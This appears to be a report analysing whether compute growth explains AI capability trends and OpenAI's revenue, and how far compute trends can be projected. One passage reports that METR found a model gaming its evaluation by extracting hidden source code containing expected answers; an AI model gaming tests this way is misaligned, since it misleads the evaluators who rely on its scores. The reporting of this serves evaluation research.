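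## Does growth in compute explain the growth of AI capabilities and revenue?

Compute has probably contributed to the growth of both AI capabilities and revenue, but the fact that they grew together doesn't show how much. Two recent arguments rely on this kind of parallel growth. One is based on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which has grown exponentially alongside compute since 2019. The other is based on OpenAI's revenue and computing capacity, which both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025.

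### A model linking time horizons to compute

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR times experts on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though growth might have sped up since 2024.

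Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that if compute growth slows, growth in time horizons will slow in the same proportion. They start from the observation that time horizons and compute each grew at a constant rate between 2019 and 2025. Their compute series covers OpenAI's research and development (R&D), meaning training runs and experiments but not answering users. They built it from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and guessed at chips, prices and utilisation to convert dollars into FLOP.

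Let Y be the time horizon, C training compute, E the compute used for experiments and A algorithmic efficiency. The first equation makes the horizon depend only on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. Write g for a continuous growth rate, and γ for the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute when algorithms stay the same. Then

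g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

The second equation is the research equation from the discussion of Moore's law, with experimental compute as the only input. In its steady state,

g_A = (l/b) × g_E

If training and experiments each keep a constant share of R&D compute, both grow at the rate of the total, g_R. Substituting gives

g_Y = γ × (1 + l/b) × g_R

If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Because everything else in the equation has been constant, Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ has been too. A constant γ also means that F is a power law.

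### How much comes from the data

The data show compute and time horizons each growing at a steady rate, so the ratio between the two rates is also steady, as it would be for any two exponentials. The claim that slower growth in compute would proportionally slow the growth in horizons comes from the model's equations rather than the data, and above all from the assumption that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms.

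Whitfill and colleagues say they chose this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple. They acknowledge that it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research keep improving algorithms without more hardware. In an appendix, they add human researchers as a second input. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year and researchers given about two-thirds of the weight, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

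That small difference depends on compute still having a large role in research. Suppose instead that algorithms improve independently of compute. The table uses the paper's estimates of γ (0.454) and algorithmic progress (3.5x a year), and assumes training compute has been growing 5x a year. Under all three assumptions, the horizon has been doubling every 6.4 months. The growth rate of compute then halves, from 5x to 2.2x a year.

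| What improves algorithms | Fall in the growth rate of the horizon | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute alone | 50 per cent | 12.7 months |
| Experimental compute and researchers | about 45 per cent | 11.6 months |
| Something unrelated to compute | 28 per cent | 8.9 months |

*Author's calculations, except for the 45 per cent.*

Steady growth up to 2025 is consistent with every row of the table. Even the conclusion that γ was constant depends partly on the assumptions, because accelerating algorithmic progress could have offset a falling γ.

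Whitfill and colleagues also notice that OpenAI's compute and horizon lines have nearly the same slope, but say their theory doesn't require this. With their estimates, γ × (1 + l/b) is 0.454 × 1.95, or 0.89 (author's arithmetic). The product is close to 1 only because the elasticity γ happens to be near one-half and the other term near 2.

### The Llama and Qwen test

The model's assumption that F is a power law can be tested without relying on dates. If it holds, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among models that share the same algorithms, and the slope should be the same across model families.

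Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes trained in much the same way. They estimated most horizons from results on other benchmarks. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. They let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level, but fitted a single slope to all 30 data points. That slope accounted for 90.6 per cent of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

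The points level off at the top, possibly because every Llama 3.1 model trained on the same text, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to estimate the compute each model would have needed to reach the same error, with that compute split optimally between parameters and data. This adjustment raised R² to 0.949. A curve that allows γ to fall as compute grows fitted better still, with an R² of 0.972, and the fitted curve bends downwards.

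A power law is therefore a reasonable approximation over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive, since it comes from only two families and shows some sign of diminishing returns. The test also has a more basic limit, because holding algorithms fixed removes A from the comparison. It can support a constant γ, but it can't show what makes algorithms improve, and the forecast for a compute slowdown depends mostly on an assumption about that.

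### How a slowdown turns into a delay

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. They assume that computation per dollar improves as fast as it did from 2018 to 2025. On this basis, compute keeps growing at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows.

On this path, AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability the same milestone comes seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer because the 80 per cent horizon is shorter to begin with, so more of the remaining growth has to happen after the slowdown. If the growth rate falls from g to h when a milestone is still a logarithmic distance d away, the delay is

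d × (1/h − 1/g)

If the doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen, a milestone four doublings away arrives 28 months later than it would have, and one eight doublings away arrives 56 months later (author's arithmetic).

If returns diminish, so that γ falls as compute grows, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the delay to a one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability rises from two years to seven. The two curves fit the Llama and Qwen data almost equally well, with R² of 0.949 and 0.972, so a slight bend in the curve fitted to 30 data points adds five years to the forecast delay.

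### Capabilities sped up after 2024

Later measurements cast doubt on the first observation, that horizons grew at a constant rate. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its set of 170 tasks with a set of 228 and re-estimated the doubling times.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth factor, new tasks* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6x a year |
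| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9x a year |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17x a year |

*Author's conversion. The first row uses old estimates for models from before 2023.*

On the new tasks, the horizon's logarithmic growth rate since 2024 is 2.2 times its rate for the whole period. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, the logarithmic growth rate of R&D compute should have increased by the same factor. Growth of 5x a year would have had to rise to about 35x a year (author's arithmetic), but OpenAI's total computing power grew only about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025.

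The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. It gives no confidence interval for the trend since 2024. In March 2026, after publishing these figures, it corrected an error in its fitting method. But the doubling time since 2024 is far below seven months on both sets of tasks, so the change of tasks alone can't explain the speed-up.

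The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, shows a similar change. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Reasoning models learn to work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year.

Over the same years, Epoch AI's fitted growth in training compute stayed at 5x a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude. If compute alone explained the index, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points for non-reasoning models and about 20 points at the frontier since reasoning models appeared (author's arithmetic). Developers had therefore either found a way to get more capability from each increase in compute or increased some kind of compute that the 5x figure doesn't measure well.

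The 5x figure comes from a single line fitted to data with few reliable estimates after mid-2025, so it could miss a change in the growth rate of compute. But OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which makes an undetected speed-up in the growth of the largest runs less likely.

### Which compute should count?

A defender of the compute explanation can reply that developers have changed how they use compute, which the total doesn't show. Reinforcement learning was a small part of training before 2024, so it could grow very fast without much effect on the total. In a hypothetical example, if a developer goes from 99 units of ordinary training and 1 of reinforcement learning to 250 of each, total compute grows 5x and reinforcement learning grows 250x. If reinforcement learning is what makes models good at long tasks, the length of tasks they can complete could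 start growing faster while total compute stays on trend.

If this explanation is right, growth in time horizons should slow once reinforcement learning uses a large share of training compute, because its compute can't then keep growing much faster than the total. An online post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that horizons have recently grown about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024, and for this reason predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

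Inference and experiments could have a similar effect. A model that reasons for longer uses more compute on each answer, and that compute doesn't count as training. Experiments already use most of a developer's R&D compute, and in one calculation Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses only a tenth. A developer could increase its experimental compute faster for years without changing the size of its largest training run.

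METR's more recent results can't yet show whether growth in time horizons has slowed. In May 2026, METR added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested in the same setup. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

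Growth in the ECI has not slowed so far, since Epoch AI still put it at 14 points a year in November 2026. But the evidence from work inside companies is more mixed than the evidence from benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' unaided success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight.

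Fitting METR's kind of curve through those two bands gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This report's calculation is rough and extends the curves to tasks shorter than either band, so the 80 per cent figures are especially uncertain. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* similarly finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. On METR's own tasks, by contrast, the trends at 50 and 80 per cent are very similar. The growth rate that compute has to explain may therefore depend on the kind of task and the reliability required.

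### A speed-up without faster growth in training compute

The most direct evidence about training compute comes from Anthropic. METR researchers spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, with access to internal data on compute and unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that the speed-up was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute".

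Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though METR considers that number very uncertain. If this is even roughly right, it challenges the assumption that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. AI systems that write code and run experiments act as extra research labour, which Whitfill and colleagues' main model leaves out.

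Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that compute for experiments deserves much more of the credit. He uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers more productive, each unit of experimental compute becomes more useful, so the company has a strong incentive to buy more. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the speed-up from 80 per cent to less than half. When labour and R&D compute both double, progress doubles, and compute accounts for 45 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale (author's arithmetic).

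In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. By the same formula, 12 times the labour with unchanged R&D compute would make progress 3.9 times as fast, about double what METR found. Doubling the speed of progress through labour alone would take 3.5 times the labour (author's arithmetic). METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

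Even if everyone agreed on the amounts, the split of credit between compute and AI would depend on which question they asked. In Tadepalli's account, Anthropic buys more compute because AI has made compute more useful. We would credit the gain from this extra compute to compute if we asked what would have happened with the same AI tools and less compute, but to AI if we asked what would have happened without the tools.

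Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

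The speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR warns that growth may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, and that the index measures tasks that are easy to check. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in the growth rate. The case for a faster rate depends on adding unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

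The most useful evidence would be separate yearly figures from several developers for pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and inference, especially where these grew at different rates. If reinforcement learning explains the speed-up, horizons should have risen fastest at the developers that expanded it most, and growth should slow once its share stops rising. A developer whose experimental compute stalled while its AI tools kept improving would test the other assumption. Under Whitfill and colleagues' main model, its progress in algorithms would fade. Greenblatt's model gives labour more than half the weight, so better tools could sustain that progress.

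### OpenAI's three points

In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, made a similar argument about revenue in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). She wrote that the company's ability to serve customers, as measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute". She measured compute in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power and revenue as annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of sales at their current pace.

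| Year | Compute | Revenue | Revenue per gigawatt* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

*Author's calculation.*

If revenue follows a power law in compute, the exponent from the first and last rows is

ln(20/2) / ln(1.9/0.2) = 2.303 / 2.251 = 1.02

A regression through all three points gives the same answer. An exponent of 1 means that doubling compute goes with doubling revenue.

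Three points are barely enough to test the fit, and the figures in the first row have only one significant digit, so 0.2 GW could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, and $2 billion anything from $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. With those ranges, the exponent could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.3 (author's arithmetic).

The relationship between revenue and compute also depends on whether compute is measured in electricity or computation. Revenue grew roughly one-to-one with OpenAI's electrical power, which rose 9.5-fold in two years. But chips do about 40 per cent more computation per watt each year, so its computing power grew about 19-fold. The exponent for computing power is 2.303 / 2.92, or 0.79, so a tenfold increase in computing power goes with about six times the revenue (author's arithmetic).

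### Did compute limit sales?

OpenAI argues that it had more demand than it could serve. Friar calls compute the scarcest resource in AI and writes that OpenAI "firmly" believes more of it would have brought in customers and revenue faster. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, calling more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue", and notes that OpenAI was raising money from investors at the time. A company short of capacity would have to limit use, delay products or turn customers away, and records of that would be better evidence that a lack of compute held back revenue than two matching curves are.

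The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the figures but doubts the explanation. He thinks the match is closer than anyone would have expected, and it isn't clear whether the compute figures include research. His main objection is to the idea that revenue grows with compute to the power of almost exactly 1. In published scaling laws, a model's error falls with compute to the power of about −0.05, so halving the error takes 20 doublings of compute. Revenue then depends on how much customers value a better model, how hard rivals compete and how many new customers remain. Ord finds it hard to believe that all these factors would combine to give an exponent so close to 1, and that it would stay there while developers moved from larger training runs to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

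This objection works against the idea that compute raises revenue by making models better, but it is weaker against the idea that OpenAI sells compute. If a constant share of capacity serves paying users at a constant price per gigawatt, revenue is proportional to capacity whatever the scaling laws are. But Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so the share serving customers could have changed a lot.

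Ord thinks reverse causation more likely, with growing revenue determining how much compute OpenAI can afford. This would also produce an exponent of 1. If the company spends a constant share *s* of its revenue R on compute, at a price *p* per gigawatt, its capacity is

K = s × R / p

and revenue per gigawatt, p/s, is constant. Computation per dollar and per watt have improved at similar rates, so a given amount of spending buys a similar number of gigawatts each year but more and more computing power. Revenue should then match gigawatts more closely than computing power, as it does. However, competition that forced OpenAI to cut its prices as fast as computation got cheaper would produce the same pattern.

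Ord raises a third possibility, that OpenAI chooses how much revenue to take in. A company can keep prices low to gain users or raise them to bring in money, so it could aim to keep revenue growing as fast as investment. In that case, investors' expectations would explain both curves.

Friar describes causation in both directions, a "flywheel" in which compute leads to better models, then adoption, then revenue, which pays for more compute. She also writes that OpenAI commits capital in stages, in response to signs of demand. But she says capacity requires commitments years in advance, and Epoch AI says a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so OpenAI can't have ordered most of its 2025 capacity in response to its 2025 sales. It could have ordered that capacity because it expected those sales, or rented capacity that others had already built.

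### Revenue and capacity in 2026

Across the industry, revenue hasn't grown one-to-one with computing power. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in the first months of 2026. The 2026 figure extrapolates from part of a year and is unconfirmed. In the year to mid-2026, the world's installed computing power grew 2.6x and its capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6x. Some of the difference could come from these companies using a larger share of the world's chips.

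Comparing companies would be more informative. Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic's at 10x. If revenue follows compute one for one, Anthropic's compute must also have grown about tenfold a year. If it grew much less, the steady $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt describes OpenAI's business in those three years and can't be a general rule.

If OpenAI's revenue grows 3x to 4x for another year, it would reach $60–80 billion by the end of 2026. At the 2025 ratio of revenue to capacity, that would correspond to about 6 to 8 GW (author's projection from unconfirmed growth rates). A large departure from that ratio in either direction would break the pattern, but price changes or a shift of chips from research to customers could cause such a departure even if compute limits sales.

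OpenAI's longer-term plans imply much slower growth. The Decoder reports a revenue target of $145 billion for 2029. Reaching that from $20 billion in 2025 would require growth of 1.6x a year (author's arithmetic). The Decoder also reports that OpenAI expects a cash outflow of around $115 billion by 2029, so investors would have to pay for part of the compute.

As with wartime production, the best test would be a change in capacity that demand didn't cause, such as a fire or a late power connection that delayed a data centre OpenAI was counting on. If compute limits sales, sales should fall short of plan soon after the delay. If revenue limits compute instead, sales should continue much as before, at least until older capacity fills up.

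## How far ahead can a steady growth rate be projected?

An analyst can extend a trend without knowing what causes it, and the result is often close for a year or two. After that, errors build up quickly. AI compute poses a further problem because not all of the trends behind its growth can continue for more than a few years.

### Two ways to extend a line

Let y be the natural logarithm of compute and μ its yearly growth rate. One way to describe steady growth is a fixed trend line:

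y(t) = a + μt + e(t)

Here e(t) is the year's deviation from the line, unrelated to the deviation of the year before. If this year's largest model used twice as much compute as the line implies, a forecaster using this equation expects next year's model to be back on the line. The alternative is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here the shock n(t) never fades, so the same forecaster would expect compute to stay at twice its old path from now on.

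Farmer and Lafond worked out how fast the errors of a random-walk forecast grow. Suppose s is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate μ, and h the number of years ahead. In its simplest form, the result is

error variance = s² × (h + h²/m)

The h term comes from future shocks, whose variances add up year by year. The h²/m term comes from error in the estimated growth rate. That estimate is an average of m changes, so its variance is s²/m. Over h years the error is multiplied by h, which multiplies its variance by h².

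If s = 0.5, a typical year's growth factor is off by about 1.65x. With six past changes and a forecast four years ahead, the variance is 0.25 × (4 + 16/6) = 1.67, so the standard deviation is 1.29. The 95 per cent range is 1.96 × 1.29 = 2.53 either way, which is a factor of between 12 and 13. A central forecast of 5x growth a year implies a 625-fold rise in compute over four years, but anything from 50-fold to 7,800-fold would be unsurprising. Those limits correspond to average growth of 2.7x and 9.4x a year (author's arithmetic).

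A fixed trend line fitted to data with the same year-to-year scatter gives a range of only 3.3x in either direction. If the forecaster knew the growth rate exactly, the range would be 2x at any horizon (author's arithmetic). Most of a trend line's apparent precision therefore comes from assuming that shocks fade.

Both kinds of deviation occur in AI compute. A bad estimate of one model's compute has no effect on the next model, but a new data centre is still there a year later. Seven annual points are too few to show which kind dominates. Farmer and Lafond found that most of their series were too short for the usual tests, even though they were often 15 or 20 years long.

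The random walk has its own weakness, because the average of the yearly changes depends only on the first and last values. In the example, a twofold error in the latest value shifts both the forecast's starting point and its growth rate, so the error in the four-year forecast is 3.2-fold (author's arithmetic).

### The record on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on historical cost data for 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. At each date, they estimated the trend from the five most recent yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted.

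They attribute the excess to good and bad years coming in runs. With the amount of clustering that best fits their data, the range in the example widens from about 12x to 25x. The formula also treats s as known, but a forecaster has to estimate it from the same six changes. Allowing for that estimation error alone gives a range of 28x, and allowing for both the error and the clustering gives about 70x (author's arithmetic, using formulas that are only approximate for such short series).

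Faster-improving technologies were also less predictable. The cost of transistors fell at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year, with an s of 0.24, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell at 84 per cent a year, with an s of 0.83. Extending the fitted line to growth of 5x a year would give an s of about 1.2 (author's arithmetic). Growth that fast is far outside the data, and compute used is a different kind of quantity from cost, but the result suggests that an s of 0.5 is not a pessimistic choice.

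The test makes forecasting look somewhat easier than it is in practice. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Even for the remaining technologies, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to overestimate progress.

The errors shrank as the length of the history, m, rose from 4 to 16, as one would expect if growth rates are fairly stable. The 5x trend for language models covers only about six years.

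### Why early data can't show a ceiling

Both equations let growth continue for ever. The usual equation for an S-curve is the logistic. If E is the exponential it follows at first and L is the limit, the curve is

x = E / (1 + E/L)

Rearranging gives x/E = 1 − x/L, so the curve falls short of the exponential by the percentage of the limit already reached. The growth rate falls by the same percentage. The table applies this to a quantity that starts out growing 5x a year.

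| Share of the limit reached | Shortfall below the exponential | Current growth rate | Time since 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 4.9x a year | −18 months |
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 4.3x a year | 0 |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 2.2x a year | 16 months |
| 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 1.2x a year | 33 months |

*Author's calculations.*

At a tenth of the limit, the shortfall is 10 per cent, which is too small to detect for an analyst whose compute estimates may be wrong by a factor of two or three. The growth rate of 4.3x is also within Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x for frontier language models. Yet the quantity would reach half its limit 16 months later, and 16 months after that it would have almost stopped growing.

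Growth that runs into a real limit may not follow this curve, and might slow earlier or more gradually. But if growth stays close to exponential until late, we can only learn about the limit from evidence other than the curve.

### When training runs stop getting longer

Epoch AI compared the 1.4x yearly growth in the length of frontier training runs with an estimate of the longest run worth doing. A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and algorithms. Beyond a certain run length, starting later is the better choice.

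A simplified version of the argument shows where. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length d that must end on a fixed date delivers useful computation in proportion to

d × e^(−gd)

This is largest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI assumed that algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year and price-performance 1.35x, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40. The best length is therefore 0.71 years, or 8.6 months (author's derivation), which matches Epoch AI's median (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months).

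On the old trend, frontier runs would reach that length in May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If duration then stops growing and no other factor speeds up to compensate, growth in training compute falls from 5x to 5/1.4 = 3.6x a year, and the doubling time rises from 5.2 months to 6.5 (author's arithmetic).

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post that bases its forecast on chip counts, gets almost the same rate for the machines alone. GPT-4 trained on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and one site was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. That is a 160-fold rise in raw speed over four years, or 3.55x a year. Multiplying by 1.4 to account for longer training runs gives 5.0x (author's arithmetic). The agreement is encouraging, but the estimates are not independent, because outsiders also use chip counts to estimate training compute. The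 2026 figure was also a plan.

The nine-month limit is economic, so developers could exceed it at some cost. It also gets shorter when progress is faster. If algorithmic efficiency grows 6x a year, the upper end of Epoch AI's range, the best run length drops to 5.7 months (author's arithmetic). Developers could make up for the lost growth by adding chips faster or spreading a run over several sites, but this requires faster growth in another factor that also has limits.

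### A part can't outgrow the whole

A laboratory's chips are part of the world's stock. If a share σ of the stock grows by a factor of *a* each year and the whole stock by a smaller factor *b*, the share reaches 100 per cent after

ln(1/σ) / ln(a/b) years

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, their share starts at 20 per cent, and their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. At these rates, it would reach 100 per cent after 5.6 years (author's arithmetic).

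The result is sensitive to *b*, and 3x now looks too high. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that new capacity has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. If the whole stock grew at that rate, the two companies would hold all of it after 3.4 years, around the middle of 2029 (author's arithmetic). They would have to slow down before then, because other companies won't give up all their chips.

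The laboratories are still gaining share. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. But spending can grow faster than computing power when prices rise, and Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 per cent by May 2026.

A training run in turn uses part of its developer's compute, so the same formula applies. Giving the largest runs a bigger share of that compute only delays the slowdown.

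Once the shares stop rising, the largest developers can grow only as fast as the chip supply. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up 4x growth would then require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, three doublings would take it to $8 trillion in 2030 (author's arithmetic). Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI makes the economy itself grow much faster. Even flat spending would add to the stock of chips for years, so Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly.

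### Capital, power and lead times

Growth could slow before it reaches any of these limits if each expansion takes longer to build than the last, as Edelman and Ho argued in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025). They expect investors to expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns on each stage before paying for the next, with longer waits as the sums grow.

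| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

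OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. Extending that trend would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. But one estimate is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times, which would delay the cluster to about 2035.

The length of the delay, five years, is much less certain than its direction. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would produce a delay of about two years (author's arithmetic). The rest of the five years comes from letting the waits accumulate from stage to stage. In their closing remarks, Edelman and Ho also refer to eight months per tenfold increase and say that four is plausible.

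A year later, spending had sped up. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Companies also have not always waited for returns before committing money. Anthropic's draft prospectus lists at least $518 billion of computing commitments over about ten years, and the company must pay about 80 per cent of that whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a Reuters report relayed by Inc. Russia.

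Those contracts will keep spending going through a bad year, but they can't sustain the present growth rate. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If its spending kept growing 4x a year, it would spend $518 billion in a little over two years (author's arithmetic).

Physical delays are easier to find. The Week's *Data centers* describes shortages of workers and gas turbines, limited grid connections and slow permits. Oracle issued a force majeure notice over a project in New Mexico after regulators blocked a gas pipeline. Such a notice protects a company from liability for events outside its control. Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned data-centre capacity may be completed in the near term.

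A shortfall of half would put a quantity that doubles every nine months nine months behind schedule (author's arithmetic). It would lower the growth rate permanently only if the missing share kept growing. Announced plans were probably never a good forecast, since developers often propose more sites than they expect to finish.

### Forecasts from the 3.4-month trend

OpenAI's 2018 doubling time of 3.4 months, or growth of 11.5x a year (author's arithmetic), gave forecasters an extreme case. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a US House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years.

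In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could afford the growth in AI compute. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and assumed that computation gets ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. The largest experiments would then become ten times more expensive every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Their cost would reach $20 billion, roughly the research budget of the largest technology companies, in about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1 per cent of US GDP, in 5 to 6 years. Much cheaper hardware might add another 3 or 4 years, so he estimated that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most.

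Carey was right that the growth rate couldn't last, but developers never reached his spending limits. By early 2025, well after his date for reaching the private limit, the hardware for the largest training run cost only about $3 billion, Epoch AI estimates. Carey had warned that his dates were upper bounds and that growth might slow sooner.

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a post revised in 2019, Garfinkel argued that the OpenAI trend was evidence against very capable AI being close, though many people had taken it as a sign that it was. If compute had been growing faster than people thought, each increase must have produced less progress than they thought, and the growth must also be harder to sustain. He compared the situation to drug research, where rapidly rising spending has produced new medicines at only a steady rate, which the industry sees as bad news. Barring major changes,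 he expected AI progress to slow fairly soon and to disappoint.

Compute growth did slow, to 5x a year since 2020 by Epoch AI's estimate. Progress in capabilities didn't slow with it, and time horizons began growing faster after 2024. Garfinkel was right about past returns, but his forecast also depended on future returns staying as low. Developers then moved from games to language models and found better algorithms, which changed how much capability a given amount of compute could produce.

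Lohn and Musser (2022) made the most precise forecasts in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that has the same title as OpenAI's analysis. If the trend continued and computation got no cheaper, one model would cost more than the entire American economy produces in a year by June 2026. If computation per dollar doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027. Chips would run out even sooner, since by December 2025 a single model would need every graphics processor in every data centre for three years.

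The assumed growth is so fast that errors in the inputs barely change these dates. A tenfold error in the supply of chips equals 3.3 doublings, or 11 months at 3.4 months each (author's arithmetic). Lohn and Musser similarly found that it would delay the chip limit by a year. The calculation is very good evidence that the trend had to break, but it can't be used to predict the rate that would replace it.

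They suspected that the break had already happened, since GPT-3 lay below the line, and wrote that growth "will probably slow rather than end abruptly". They were right about this, but less so in expecting future progress to rely far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. Efficiency improved, but compute also rose about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4 (author's arithmetic).

### Forecasting from the curve or from its components

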